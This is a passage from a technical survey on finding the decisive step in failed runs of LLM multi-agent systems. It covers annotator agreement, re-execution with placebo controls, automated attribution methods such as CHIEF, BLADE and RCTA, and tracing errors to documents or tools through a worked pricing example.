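AgentRx's rule depends on whether the run recovered, and TraceElephant's depends on whether it still could have. A mistake remains recoverable as long as a later agent is responsible for catching it. The old price was recoverable until the checker missed it at s7, so TraceElephant's rule selects s7. If the checker had been responsible only for arithmetic, no later agent would have been responsible for noticing the old list, and the rule would select s2.

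The formula would be hard to apply without the duties, because a language model could do almost anything next. There is always some chance, for example, that the writer recomputes the whole quote at s8. The duties limit which continuations an annotator has to take seriously. This is another reason to save the agents' instructions with the log.

| Rule | Step in the pricing run | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
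| Earliest mistake whose correction leads to success, if later steps are correct | s2 | finding where false information entered |
| First failure from which the run never recovers | s2 | long runs with many repaired slips |
| Single correction that leads to success, with other mistakes left in place | s7 | finding the smallest repair |
| Last missed chance to recover | s7 (s2 if the checker's duty was arithmetic alone) | finding safeguards that did not work |

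None of these is the correct rule for every case, because they serve different purposes.

If a developer repaired only the checker, the superseded list would remain in place for the next quote. Repairing only the retriever would make this quote worse. The differences also matter for research, because a method that selects s2 would be correct under AgentRx's rule but wrong under TraceElephant's.

### How far annotators agree

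Choosing the decisive step by hand is slow, and experts are often unsure. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on it (30.9, 30.2 and 23.2), or 27 minutes per failed run. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed those until everyone agreed. Each run had only one annotator at first, so *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* reports disagreement only for the uncertain labels.

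Before discussion, Krippendorff's alpha for TraceElephant's labels was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Krippendorff recommended at least 0.8 for reliable data and 0.667 for tentative conclusions, so the step labels fall just short of even the lower threshold. The annotators later agreed on every label, but they could have agreed on the wrong step. It is also unclear how many runs the two figures cover, because alpha requires at least two labels per run, yet *Seeing the Whole Elephant* describes the runs in this round as divided among the annotators.

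AgentRx reports a much higher kappa, 0.89, but it seems to measure agreement on the type of failure rather than on the step. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the 170 runs, and 0.89 is the mean of the kappas for the three pairs (0.93, 0.87 and 0.90). Barke and colleagues' introduction applies the figure to the annotation as a whole, including the step, but where they explain the calculation, they present it as evidence that their nine failure categories are well defined. Two annotators can agree that an agent misread a tool's output and still disagree about the step at which that error made the run certain to fail.

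### Runs with several valid causes

Some disagreement remains because a run can have more than one reasonable explanation. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labeled every step of 289 runs by Captain-Agent and Magentic-One. They could mark any number of steps as contributing to the failure, and they explained what the agent should have done instead.

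| Experts who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| Only one | 56.1% |

Experts can disagree about which step caused the failure because they expect different strategies. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, so she or he blamed a different step than a colleague who thought they could start by writing code. The researchers suggest ranking steps by how many experts marked them, so that a developer starts with the steps every expert marked.

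The experts were deliberately given no guidance on which perspective to take, so they could apply any of the rules above. A shared rule would probably have raised their agreement, though the TraceElephant figures suggest that some disagreement would have remained. In and colleagues also argue that earlier benchmarks made automatic methods look worse than they are by counting a reasonable answer as wrong if it differed from the only label.

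Language models also disagree about which step caused a failure. *ReCast* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 for the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. The models' valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs (51%), and two of three agreed for another 346. People had to review the other 384.

In the pricing run, two different repairs would have saved the quote: correcting s7 alone, or correcting s2 and s5 together. If the checker had been responsible only for arithmetic, only the second repair would work, and correcting one mistake at a time would not identify any step as the cause. A fuller diagnosis would therefore list the smallest sets of corrections that lead to success. The number of sets to test grows quickly, because $m$ suspected mistakes can form $2^m - 1$ sets, which is 7 for three suspects and 1,023 for ten. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead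 divides the credit among interacting steps.

### Testing a cause by running the system again

All these labels rest on someone's judgment of what would have happened after a correction. Re-execution tests that directly:

1. Restore the files, databases and messages to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace the agent's action with a corrected one.
3. Let the same agents continue to the end on their own, many times, because their outputs vary.
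4. Do the same with the original action, and compare the success rates.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on this test, using a simulated online shop. They measure the effect of a correction as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{S_{\text{corrected}} - S_{\text{original}}}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of continuations with each action, here 5, and each $S$ is the number of them that succeed. They call the runs with the original action a placebo, because these give the agent another attempt without any correction.

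The placebo matters because agents often succeed on a second attempt. When Canale and Soulis restarted 62 failed runs from random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. An investigator without a placebo could have credited those successes to a correction. In another collection of failures that they cite, unguided reruns repaired only 6.9%.

To see what the test would show in the pricing run, suppose that on a rerun the analyst reads the discount rule correctly one time in three. The checker notices a wrong quote one time in ten, and the team then always repairs it. The success rates would be:

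| Step tested | Original action | Corrected action |
|---|---|---|
| s2 | 10% | 40% |
| s5 | 10% | 10% |
| s7 | 0% | 100% |

With the price corrected at s2, the quote succeeds if the analyst reads the rule correctly (1/3) or if the analyst misreads it and the checker notices ($2/3 \times 1/10$), a total probability of 40%. Correcting s5 has no effect, because the old price is already in the run. The test measures the effect of each correction, but the investigator still needs a rule to choose between s2, the earliest step where a correction has an effect, and s7, where a correction has the largest effect.

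A real case from Canale and Soulis shows the same ambiguity. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run of 44 steps failed because an email was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed one correction:

| Step | Correction | Successes with correction | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | send a better email (nine models) | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
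| 34 | look up an order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | look up a different order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | refund 12.26 instead of 2.66 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The email at step 43 is the clearest repair, but looking up the right order nine steps earlier may also help. The change at step 42 seems to have made things worse. Across all 62 failures, corrections at the step that most other models chose raised the success rate by 48.1 points, and corrections at other steps raised it by 30.5. For five failures, no model's correction worked, and some of those runs may have needed more than one correction.

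### How many runs the test needs

Small numbers of reruns can mislead. Three successes in 5 runs versus 0 in 5 gives a p-value of about 0.17 (Fisher's exact test), so the order lookup at step 34 may have had no effect. Five runs per arm are enough for the benchmark's reported average over 62 failures, but seldom enough to judge a single failure.

Let $p_0$ be the success rate with the original action, $p_1$ the rate with the correction, and $\bar p$ their mean. A standard formula for the number of runs in each arm is

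$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

The constants correspond to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For the 10% and 40% at s2, the formula gives 31.5, so the test takes about 32 runs per arm, or 64 in all. Smaller effects take far more:

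| Original | Corrected | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 40% | 32 |
| 10% | 70% | 10 |

Testing every step this way is rarely practical. A run of 27 steps, the median in Zhao and colleagues' study of coding agents, would take 1,728 continuations. Even if no correction had any effect, there would also be a roughly even chance that at least one of the 27 appeared to help. It makes more sense to choose two or three suspect steps using the backward slice and the violated constraints, and to rerun only those.

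### How current methods use reruns

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* also measures how much reruns help its automated investigator, the GPT-4o agent from the test of logging. The investigator first proposed up to three suspect steps and what each should have produced. The system then replayed the run up to the suspected step and changed the input there to steer the agent away from the mistake. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. The paper reports the gain in step accuracy as 10%, which is a relative figure equal to about six more of the 220 runs. Without the right answer or the test results, step accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%, or about three runs.

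These reruns were a weaker test than the one described above, because the system checked only the next three steps and never the final outcome. The researchers limited the reruns because longer ones added random variation. Many failures also came from the design of the whole system, so a run could fail even after a good correction. Three steps is a reasonable limit for checking whether a particular mistake disappears, but in the pricing run, a rerun from s2 would stop at s5, before the calculator had produced a total.

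According to Canale and Soulis, AgenTracer combines replays of corrected runs with fault injection and trains a model on the resulting labels. In fault injection, a program introduces a mistake into a successful run, so if the run then fails, the responsible step is already known. The reruns are needed mainly for training, since the finished model can diagnose a new failure from its log. But injected mistakes may not resemble the ones agents make on their own. In and colleagues also question whether fully automatic labels, including those for AgenTracer's collection of about 2,500 runs, are reliable for such complex logs.

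FAMAS corrects nothing. It runs the failed task repeatedly and applies spectrum analysis, a technique from software debugging that looks for elements that appear more often in failed runs than in successful ones. One widely used score, Ochiai, illustrates the idea:

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{f}{\sqrt{F\,(f + p)}},$$

where $f$ and $p$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain element $e$, and $F$ is the number of failed runs. Suppose the pricing team fails 14 times out of 20, and the retriever opens the old list in 12 of the failures and one of the successes. Opening the old list then scores 0.89, against 0.84 for the planner's splitting of the task, which happens in every run. If the retriever opened the old list every time, the two would score the same, and the analysis could not separate them. A high score also shows only that an action and failure occur together.

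The evidence for AgenTracer and FAMAS needs independent confirmation. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found no runnable code for either method, and its attempts to rebuild them did not reproduce the published results.

### What breaks the test

**Failures that do not recur.** Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat. When they tried to collect some from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, they found only three in 210 first attempts. Even in those three cases, the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of uncorrected replays, so a correction could not raise the success rate enough to show an effect. This test may therefore be harder to use with better agents, because more of their failures will be one-off accidents.

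If a page changes between the original run and the rerun, the investigator can't tell whether the correction or the new page changed the outcome. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, stores tool results and checks browser replays, according to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026). Stored results can reproduce the steps before a correction, but the corrected agent may ask for something the original run never opened, such as the current price list in the pricing run. For browsing tasks, *CausalFlow* uses a language model to predict the outcome of a correction, which avoids the problem but replaces the test with another judgment.

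Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that irreversible actions prevent repeated runs from the same point. Rerunning a payment step 64 times, for example, could make 64 payments. The simulated shop in ReplayRCA avoids this because its entire state is data that a program can restore. Before each correction, the program repeats all the earlier actions and checks that every result matches the original exactly. To do the same, a company would need a copy of its systems that behaves as predictably, with stand-ins for email and payments.

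**Corrections that give away the answer.** If the replacement action contains the solution, a successful rerun shows little about the original mistake. To keep plans out of corrections, Canale and Soulis allow only a single action, discard free-text explanations and shorten other text. A correction can still include part of the answer. One of the replacement emails at step 43 had an amount, EUR 259.40, in its subject line. But corrections that only made the agent read something it had skipped raised success by 41.1 points, nearly as much as the 46.5 points for redoing the faulty operation directly. The comparison is rough because the failures in the two groups differ, but it suggests that many corrections worked without supplying the result.

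The risk is greater in TraceElephant's reruns because, in the main experiment, the model that wrote the guidance had seen the right answer. In the pricing run, a fair correction at s2 would tell the retriever to open the price list in force and let it find the 45 itself. Replacing 4,800 with 4,860 at s8 would succeed every time, even though the writer at s8 only had to report the number it received.

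## Locating the decisive step automatically

Rerunning a system can show whether a suspected step mattered, but testing every step of a long run this way takes thousands of continuations. Someone or something has to choose the suspects first. Most researchers give the log to a language model and ask it which agent and step caused the failure. They usually report results on Who&When, the 184 labelled failures from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*

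### Who&When and three ways of asking

The 184 runs come from 127 systems that had to answer questions requiring web searches, file reading or calculation. Captain-Agent built 126 of the systems, one per question, and each produced one run of at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One and have between 5 and 130 steps. Researchers score the two groups separately, as short logs and long logs. Both groups of logs contain what the agents wrote but not what each agent read. This kind of gap lowered accuracy in TraceElephant's tests.

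The original study compared three ways of asking a model for the agent and the step:

- *All at once*: the model reads the question and the whole log, then answers.
- *Step by step*: the model sees one more step at a time and decides whether it contains a mistake. The search ends at the first yes.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, until one step is left.

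In the pricing run, a model that reads the whole run can compare s2, s5 and s7. A step-by-step search would stop at s2 if the model detected the old price list, and otherwise continue to s5. Binary search would start by having the model choose which half of the run contains the mistake, and there is no good choice because both halves contain one.

The last two methods also depend on a series of correct judgments. If each sound step has an independent 5% chance of being flagged as a mistake, a step-by-step search reaches a mistake at step 30 in only $0.95^{29} \approx 23\%$ of runs. Binary search needs seven answers for a log of 128 steps. If each answer is right 80% of the time, all seven are right in $0.8^7 \approx 21\%$ of runs.

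The table shows the 2025 results with GPT-4o. Accuracy is averaged over short and long logs, each with and without the right answer to the original question. The last column gives the cost on long logs.

| Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy | Tokens per long log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% | none |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
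| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |

The study's two main figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, therefore come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent but was worse than guessing for finding the step. According to the researchers, judging agents requires a view of the whole run, while a single step is easy to miss in a long text. They also combined the two methods, first identifying the agent and then going through only that agent's steps. On long logs, this raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% but used about 149,000 tokens per run.

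An answer that is a few steps off can still save a developer time. On long logs, the all-at-once answer was within five steps of the label in 43.1% of runs, compared with 33.6% for the step-by-step search. For the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, exact accuracy was close to zero for all three methods. But when the researchers counted how often each method attributed failures to each agent, all three correctly ranked Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent source. Such counts can help a developer who has many failures from one system, even when most of the individual answers are wrong.

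### Newer models, same question

Newer models are much better at this. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several of them on part of Who&When:

| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
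| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

In the 2025 study, the best of the three methods with GPT-4o found the decisive step in 25.5% of short logs and 8.8% of long ones. OpenAI's o1 reached 13.8% on long logs. The newer models find the step in about half of short logs and about a third of long ones.

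The differences between these models mean little, though, because the percentages imply only 63 short and 28 long test runs. On long logs, the highest score is 11 runs out of 28 (39.3%, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 58%), and the lowest is four runs fewer, 7 out of 28 (25%, with an interval from about 13% to 43%).

### CHIEF: searching a hierarchy backwards

To help the model work out which suspicious steps led to others, several research teams first turn the log into a graph. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, describe one such method, CHIEF, which works as follows:

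1. **Divide the run into subtasks.** A model splits the log into phases, using two similar solved tasks as templates, then compares the result with the log and corrects it.
2. **Summarise the agents.** For each agent in a subtask, the model extracts what the agent observed, thought, did and produced.
3. **Draw the links.** These connect subtasks, agents, and steps that passed data to each other.
4. **Write a test for each subtask.** The test, which the paper calls a virtual oracle, lists the goal, the preconditions, the evidence to look at and the criteria for accepting the result.
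5. **Search backwards.** Starting from the last subtask, CHIEF keeps the subtasks that fail their tests. Within those it looks for suspicious agents, and within their work for suspicious steps.
6. **Screen the suspects.** CHIEF traces bad data back to the step that first turned valid input into a wrong result, and drops mistakes that a later step repaired. If agents went round in circles, it checks whether the planner kept giving the same instruction or the other agent kept failing to carry out new ones.

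In the pricing run, the subtasks might be collecting information (s2 to s4), working out the total (s5 and s6), and checking and reporting it (s7 and s8). The total at s6 would fail its test, but the calculator's inputs were already wrong, so CHIEF would look further back. It should end at s2, the earliest mistake nobody repaired. But if the test for the first subtask required only a unit price, not one from the current list, s2 would pass and CHIEF would probably choose s5.

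CHIEF found the decisive step in 45.6% of short logs and 29.3% of long ones when it used DeepSeek-V3.2 and wasn't given the right answer. The all-at-once method reached 15.9% and 5.2% in the same paper. CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens per long log, two and a half times as many as the all-at-once method.

This improvement required more than the graph. In a test with the right answer available, Wang and colleagues gave the model only the graph, without the backward search or the screening. Step accuracy on long logs rose from 5.2% to 19.0%, but agent accuracy fell from 50.0% to 37.9%. The full method reached 29.3% step accuracy and 77.6% agent accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the dense graph overloads a model that has no procedure for reading it.

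The gain may also disappear with a stronger model. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran CHIEF's published code with Claude Opus 5. CHIEF found the decisive step in 45.2% of short logs and 19.0% of long ones, slightly less often than Opus 5 did by just reading the whole log (46.4% and 22.4%). Bakish and colleagues were testing a competing method, and CHIEF's prompts may not suit Opus 5, but the result is still a reason to try the simple question first.

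Another possible limit is that CHIEF's templates come from GAIA and AssistantBench, the same two collections as the test questions. Wang and colleagues excluded the templates for the task being diagnosed, but a company's own agents may work on tasks that have no library of solved examples.

### BLADE: checking how each step used its source

A link shows where information came from, but not whether the next step read it correctly. In one failed run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. A later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ended up in the answer.

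Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, therefore check handoffs, the points at which one step takes over information from an earlier one. Their method runs on Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a given set of options instead of writing text. It has three stages:

1. **Infer the links.** For every step, Jev estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE keeps every link with a probability of at least 0.3.
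2. **Audit the handoffs.** BLADE takes up to two of the most likely sources for each step. Jev then picks one of nine labels for how the step used that source, given the requirements of the task.
3. **Choose the step.** Jev reads the whole run again, together with the links and the findings, and picks the decisive step. It can pick any step, including one without a finding, so a mistaken audit does not settle the matter.

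The nine labels fall into three groups. Some mean that the audit found no problem. Others mean that the step introduced an error, for example by misreading its source or accepting an unchecked claim as fact. The rest mean that the step inherited an existing error or repaired one. The pricing run might produce these findings:

| Handoff | Likely finding |
|---|---|
| s3 to s5 | introduced: the analyst misread the discount rule |
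| s2 to s6, s5 to s6 | inherited: the calculator used false inputs |
| s6 to s7 | introduced: the checker accepted the total without looking at its sources |
| s7 to s8 | inherited: the writer repeated the total |

The old price list is harder for BLADE to catch. The only earlier step that s2 relied on is s1, which was sound. The audit could find the problem only if the log had a separate entry for the list that the retriever opened, with enough detail to show that the list was out of date.

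Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs without giving it the right answers. These were the 184 Who&When runs and 1,044 runs from Who&When Pro, each with a deliberately introduced mistake. The table gives step accuracy as they added evidence to the whole log.

| Runs | Origin of the mistakes | Whole log only | With links | With links and audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, long logs | natural | 24.1% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
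| Who&When, short logs | natural | 50.0% | 51.6% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | introduced | 78.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | introduced | 52.6% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | introduced | 54.3% | not tested | 65.4% |

Links alone helped in three groups and slightly hurt in the fourth. Audits then added 2.4 to 3.4 points in each group. Out of more than 1,100 answers, they corrected 34 and made 5 correct ones wrong.

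This is decent evidence that the audits help, but the effect on natural failures rests on very few runs. BLADE's full gain over the whole log is four runs out of 58 on long logs and five out of 126 on short ones. As a control, Guo and colleagues attached the links and findings to randomly chosen pairs of steps. On the Who&When runs, this random evidence still did slightly better than no evidence (25.9% on long logs and 52.4% on short ones), so gains of one to three runs can evidently occur by chance.

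Introduced mistakes also seem easier to find than natural ones. In the Magentic-One runs from Who&When Pro, a decision that the audit flagged as introducing an error was the decisive step 59.5% of the time. In Who&When the figure was 11.9%, compared with 5.2% for decisions with no audit finding. Most of BLADE's test runs contain introduced mistakes, so they seem to be the easier kind. The researchers also had to remove data that gave the answer away before testing. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs from Who&When Pro, comparing each instruction with the system's progress notes would have revealed the altered step.

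BLADE matched or beat seven other methods on step accuracy in every group. But Guo and colleagues had rebuilt all seven to run on Jev, one of them without the tools it normally uses to check suspected errors, so the comparison shows which strategy suits Jev but doesn't measure how well the original methods work. BLADE is also very cheap, with an estimated total cost of about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs at Jev's published price.

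### Three other ways to narrow the search

Bakish and colleagues let a model decide how to build and read the graph. A builder agent uses search tools to look through the log, groups steps into actions of whatever size seems useful, and links actions when one inherited something from another. It labels each link with what was passed along and what went wrong as a result. After another model checks the graph, a reader agent starts at a suspicious action and follows the links backwards, verifying each claim against the original log.

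They measured each change separately on the short logs, with Opus 5 throughout:

| What the model received | Step accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4% |
| Log grouped by agent | 48.8% |
| Graph with fixed groups | 52.0% |
| Graph with flexible groups, read in one go | 50.4% |
| Graph with flexible groups, explored with tools | 55.2% |

The whole improvement is 11 more runs out of 125. On long logs, the full method reached 29.3%, the same as CHIEF's published score.

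Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent under one heading adds no information, yet it raised step accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4% for the older Claude Sonnet 4, and from 19.8% to 45.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When Sonnet 4 chose the wrong step from a raw log, it still identified the right agent in 76% of cases. These models may often have detected the mistake but misidentified the step that contained it. Grouping the steps may be the most useful result, since a team can do it with a few lines of code.

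Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, finds the step where the failure becomes visible (s8 in the pricing run) and works backwards to collect the earlier steps that fed into it. It then goes forwards through the collected steps and marks where an error begins, spreads, changes or gets corrected. Separately, it looks for loops, in which agents keep trying to solve the same problem without making progress. An agent that searches the same website ten times may cause a failure without passing on any false information, so a graph of data alone could miss it. Together, the error tracing and the loop search propose up to four steps. A model then judges, without rerunning anything, which repair would have prevented the failure.

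Liao and colleagues report that EMFA improved on the best earlier step accuracy by 3.45 points on long logs and 4.40 points on short ones. The gain on long logs equals two runs out of 58.

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) first checks which types of error occurred, then identifies the agents responsible. It gives a model a list of possible errors, each written as a claim such as "an agent deviated from the task requirements". The model reads the whole log and decides whether the log supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. It names the agents responsible only when the log supports the claim. With ten types of error and six agents, the model tests ten claims before looking for agents, instead of considering 60 combinations of error and agent.

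Reading the whole log first should help with mistakes that aren't visible in one agent's messages. For example, the analyst's statement that no discount applies looks harmless until someone compares it with what the retriever sent. Qiao and colleagues also train models for this task, using both claims that the log contradicts and claims that merely sound plausible, to teach them to tell weak evidence from strong. But VerifyMAS doesn't name a step, so someone still has to find the mistake among everything the agent did.

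### LongRCA Bench and very long runs

Even the long logs in Who&When are short compared with many runs of current agents. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, on tasks that include software repair, command-line work, travel planning and web browsing. Each run's label marks the earliest step that introduced a decisive error still unrepaired at the end. In the median run, 48 steps follow the labeled step, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 do.

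One of their travel-planning runs resembles the pricing example. At step 73, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as two-night totals. Later agents used the incorrect totals and checked the budget several times. They corrected a mistake in the cost of food and activities but did not correct the hotel price.

The researchers' own method, RCTA, first cuts the log into segments and has a model summarise each one and list suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps. Because a suspicious step may only have carried out a bad instruction, RCTA also looks up the instruction the agent received. If the planner in the pricing run had told the retriever to open the old price list, the decisive step would be s1 instead of s2.

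On LongRCA Bench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the right step in 13.2% of runs, and RCTA found it in 24.1%. With the same model, the five existing methods scored between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When. The tasks also differ, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. Within LongRCA Bench, every method did best on the shortest runs, but accuracy did not fall steadily as runs got longer. RCTA scored 23.6% on the longest group and 18.6% on the next longest.

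RCTA's agent accuracy was 51.1%. This is only 10.8 percentage points higher than the 40.3% it would have scored by always naming the agent most often at fault in each source.

A stronger model helps less than one might expect. On a sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step 17.0% of the time when it read the whole log at once and 30.0% with RCTA. Kimi K3 found it 11.0% of the time with the whole log and 31.5% with RCTA. RCTA therefore seems to improve accuracy, though it is unclear which part of it matters. When Zhang and colleagues removed four components one at a time, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 6 points, but none of the drops was statistically significant.

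People also find it hard to locate the decisive step in these runs. When two annotators labelled the same run independently, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts later settled the disagreements, so 40.3% is not a strict ceiling for automatic methods. But a program that reached it would agree with a person about as often as two people agree with each other, so RCTA's 24.1% looks less poor compared with 40.3% than with 100%.

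### What a model encodes but does not state

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail because they can't recognise the decisive step or because they don't manage to name it. They studied seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model reads a log, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. The researchers took the activations $x_k$ at the end of each step $k$ and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to give each step a score:

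$$s(x_k) = w^\top \hat{x}_k + b, \qquad \hat{e} = \arg\max_k s(x_k).$$

Here $\hat{x}_k$ is a rescaled version of $x_k$, and $w$ and $b$ are learned from runs with known decisive steps. For a new run, the probe's prediction $\hat{e}$ is the step with the highest score.

They then tried to improve the models' own answers. Attention heads are parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. In a procedure they call grafting, the researchers picked out heads that tended to focus on the decisive step, combined their votes, and strengthened the signal for the winning step number in the heads that shape the answer. The table shows the range of step accuracy across the seven models.

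| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Linear probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

Both methods beat the best prompt for every model on both kinds of log. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, meaning that they encode the decisive step much better than they state it.

That may be right, and it would fit the large gain older models made when their logs were merely grouped by agent. But the comparison favours the probe, because it learned from labelled Who&When runs and the prompts apparently didn't include any. The researchers also used labelled runs to choose the heads for grafting. A probe could learn that decisive steps tend to come at a certain point in a run, or from a certain agent, without recognising any mistake. A good control would be a classifier that sees only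 each step's position and agent. If it did nearly as well as the probe, the activations would show little about whether the model had understood the failure. The researchers also don't explain how they chose which layer's activations to report. If they chose the best layer on the test runs, the probe's scores are somewhat too high.

For now the result matters more for research than for practice. Several of the large models in the earlier table matched or beat the best probe just by answering the question, and nobody has shown that the same gap exists in models of that size.

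### Why published scores do not compare

Many papers list scores from earlier papers next to their own, but the differences often come from something other than the method, most obviously the model. The table shows different models' step accuracy on Who&When's short logs when they answered the all-at-once question without being given the right answer.

| Model | Step accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
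| GPT-4o | 13.5% | *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.8% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Jev | 50.0% | Guo and colleagues |

The gap between GPT-4o and Jev is more than 36 points, several times larger than most of the gains that new methods report.

Scores also depend on which runs are tested. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of long logs in the study by Zheng and colleagues, but in 50.0% or 58.6% in the study by Bakish and colleagues, depending on how they asked. Bakish and colleagues used all 58 long logs, while Zheng and colleagues apparently used 28 and give their average length as 29 steps. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 22.2 steps across all 184 runs, and the short logs have at most 10, so the long ones must average at least 48. Zheng and colleagues therefore probably left out the longest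 runs, unless they count steps differently from Zhang and colleagues.

Access to the right answer affects scores less predictably. It raised CHIEF's step accuracy on short logs from 45.6% to 52.0%, but lowered that of adaptive influence graphs from 55.2% to 52.0%. A score obtained with the right answer is also weak evidence of how well a method would locate errors in real use, where a developer may know only that the customer complained.

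### Choosing a method

Log length is probably the best place to start. The expectations below come from the experiments above, so a team with different agents may see quite different results.

| Situation | Method to try | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 steps | a strong model reads the whole log, with numbered steps grouped by agent | the right step about half the time |
| Dozens of steps | a graph that the model can explore, or audits of handoffs | the right step in about three runs out of ten |
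| More than 100 steps | summaries of segments, followed by the original text and earlier instructions, as in RCTA | the right step in about a quarter of runs |
| Many failures of one system | the whole-log question for every run, then a count by agent | a fair idea of which agent fails most often |
| Labelled failures and an open model | a linear probe | about what a large model achieves when asked directly |
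| The type of mistake matters more than the step | VerifyMAS | an agent and a type of error |

The choice of method also depends on what the investigator can access. A probe needs the model's activations, which providers of closed models don't offer. FAMAS needs a system that the investigator can rerun. In CHIEF's comparison, it has the highest published step accuracy on long logs, 41.4% when methods are given the right answer, but it used about 432,000 tokens per run, and TraceElephant could not reproduce its results. Where clear rules exist, the investigator can add constraints like those AgentRx writes to any of these methods.

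If the system can be restarted, the method only has to narrow the decisive step down to two or three candidates, because re-execution can then test each one. It would therefore make sense to ask the model for a short ranked list instead of a single answer. Most published scores count only the top choice, so they don't show how often the right step would be second or third.

Before relying on any method, a team should test it on its own failures, using the model and information the method will have in practice. The Who&When annotators took 27 minutes per run, and at that rate labelling 40 failures takes about 18 hours. If a method then finds the right step in 20 of the 40, its true accuracy is probably between 35% and 65%. A sample of this size is enough to reject a method that doesn't work on the team's logs, but too small to choose between two methods whose accuracy differs by five percentage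 points.

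## Tracing errors to documents, tools and memory

A developer who knows that s2 and s5 are suspects still does not know what to repair. A better search would have prevented the mistake at s2 but not the one at s5.

### Was it the step or its source?

An investigator can usually trace an error to a document, a tool or memory by answering five questions. Answering them requires the step's saved input and output, its tool log, and a record of which documents existed at the time.

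1. Did each tool return what the step asked for? If not, the tool failed.
2. Did the step receive anything that bears on its claim? If not, the claim came from the model itself.
3. Does the source say what the step reports? If not, the step misread it.
4. Is the source right for this task? If so, this step and its source are both sound, and the mistake lies elsewhere in the graph.
5. If the source is not right, could the agent have fetched one that was? If so, the search went wrong. If not, the source itself is to blame.

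At s2, the lookup succeeded and the retriever correctly reported the 40 it found in version 6. But version 7 was in force and available, so the answer comes at question 5: the right source existed, and the retriever didn't fetch it. At s5, the answer comes at question 3, because the rule gives 10% from 100 units and the analyst reported no discount for 120. (BLADE's audits of handoffs automate much the same comparison.)

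Each outcome calls for a different repair:

| Outcome | What it would look like in the pricing run | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Source wrong | the list in force has a typing error | correct the list, then find everything that used it |
| Right source not fetched | s2 opens version 6 instead of version 7 | make the search return only the list in force |
| Source misread | s5 reads a threshold of 200 into the rule | reword the rule, or let a program apply it |
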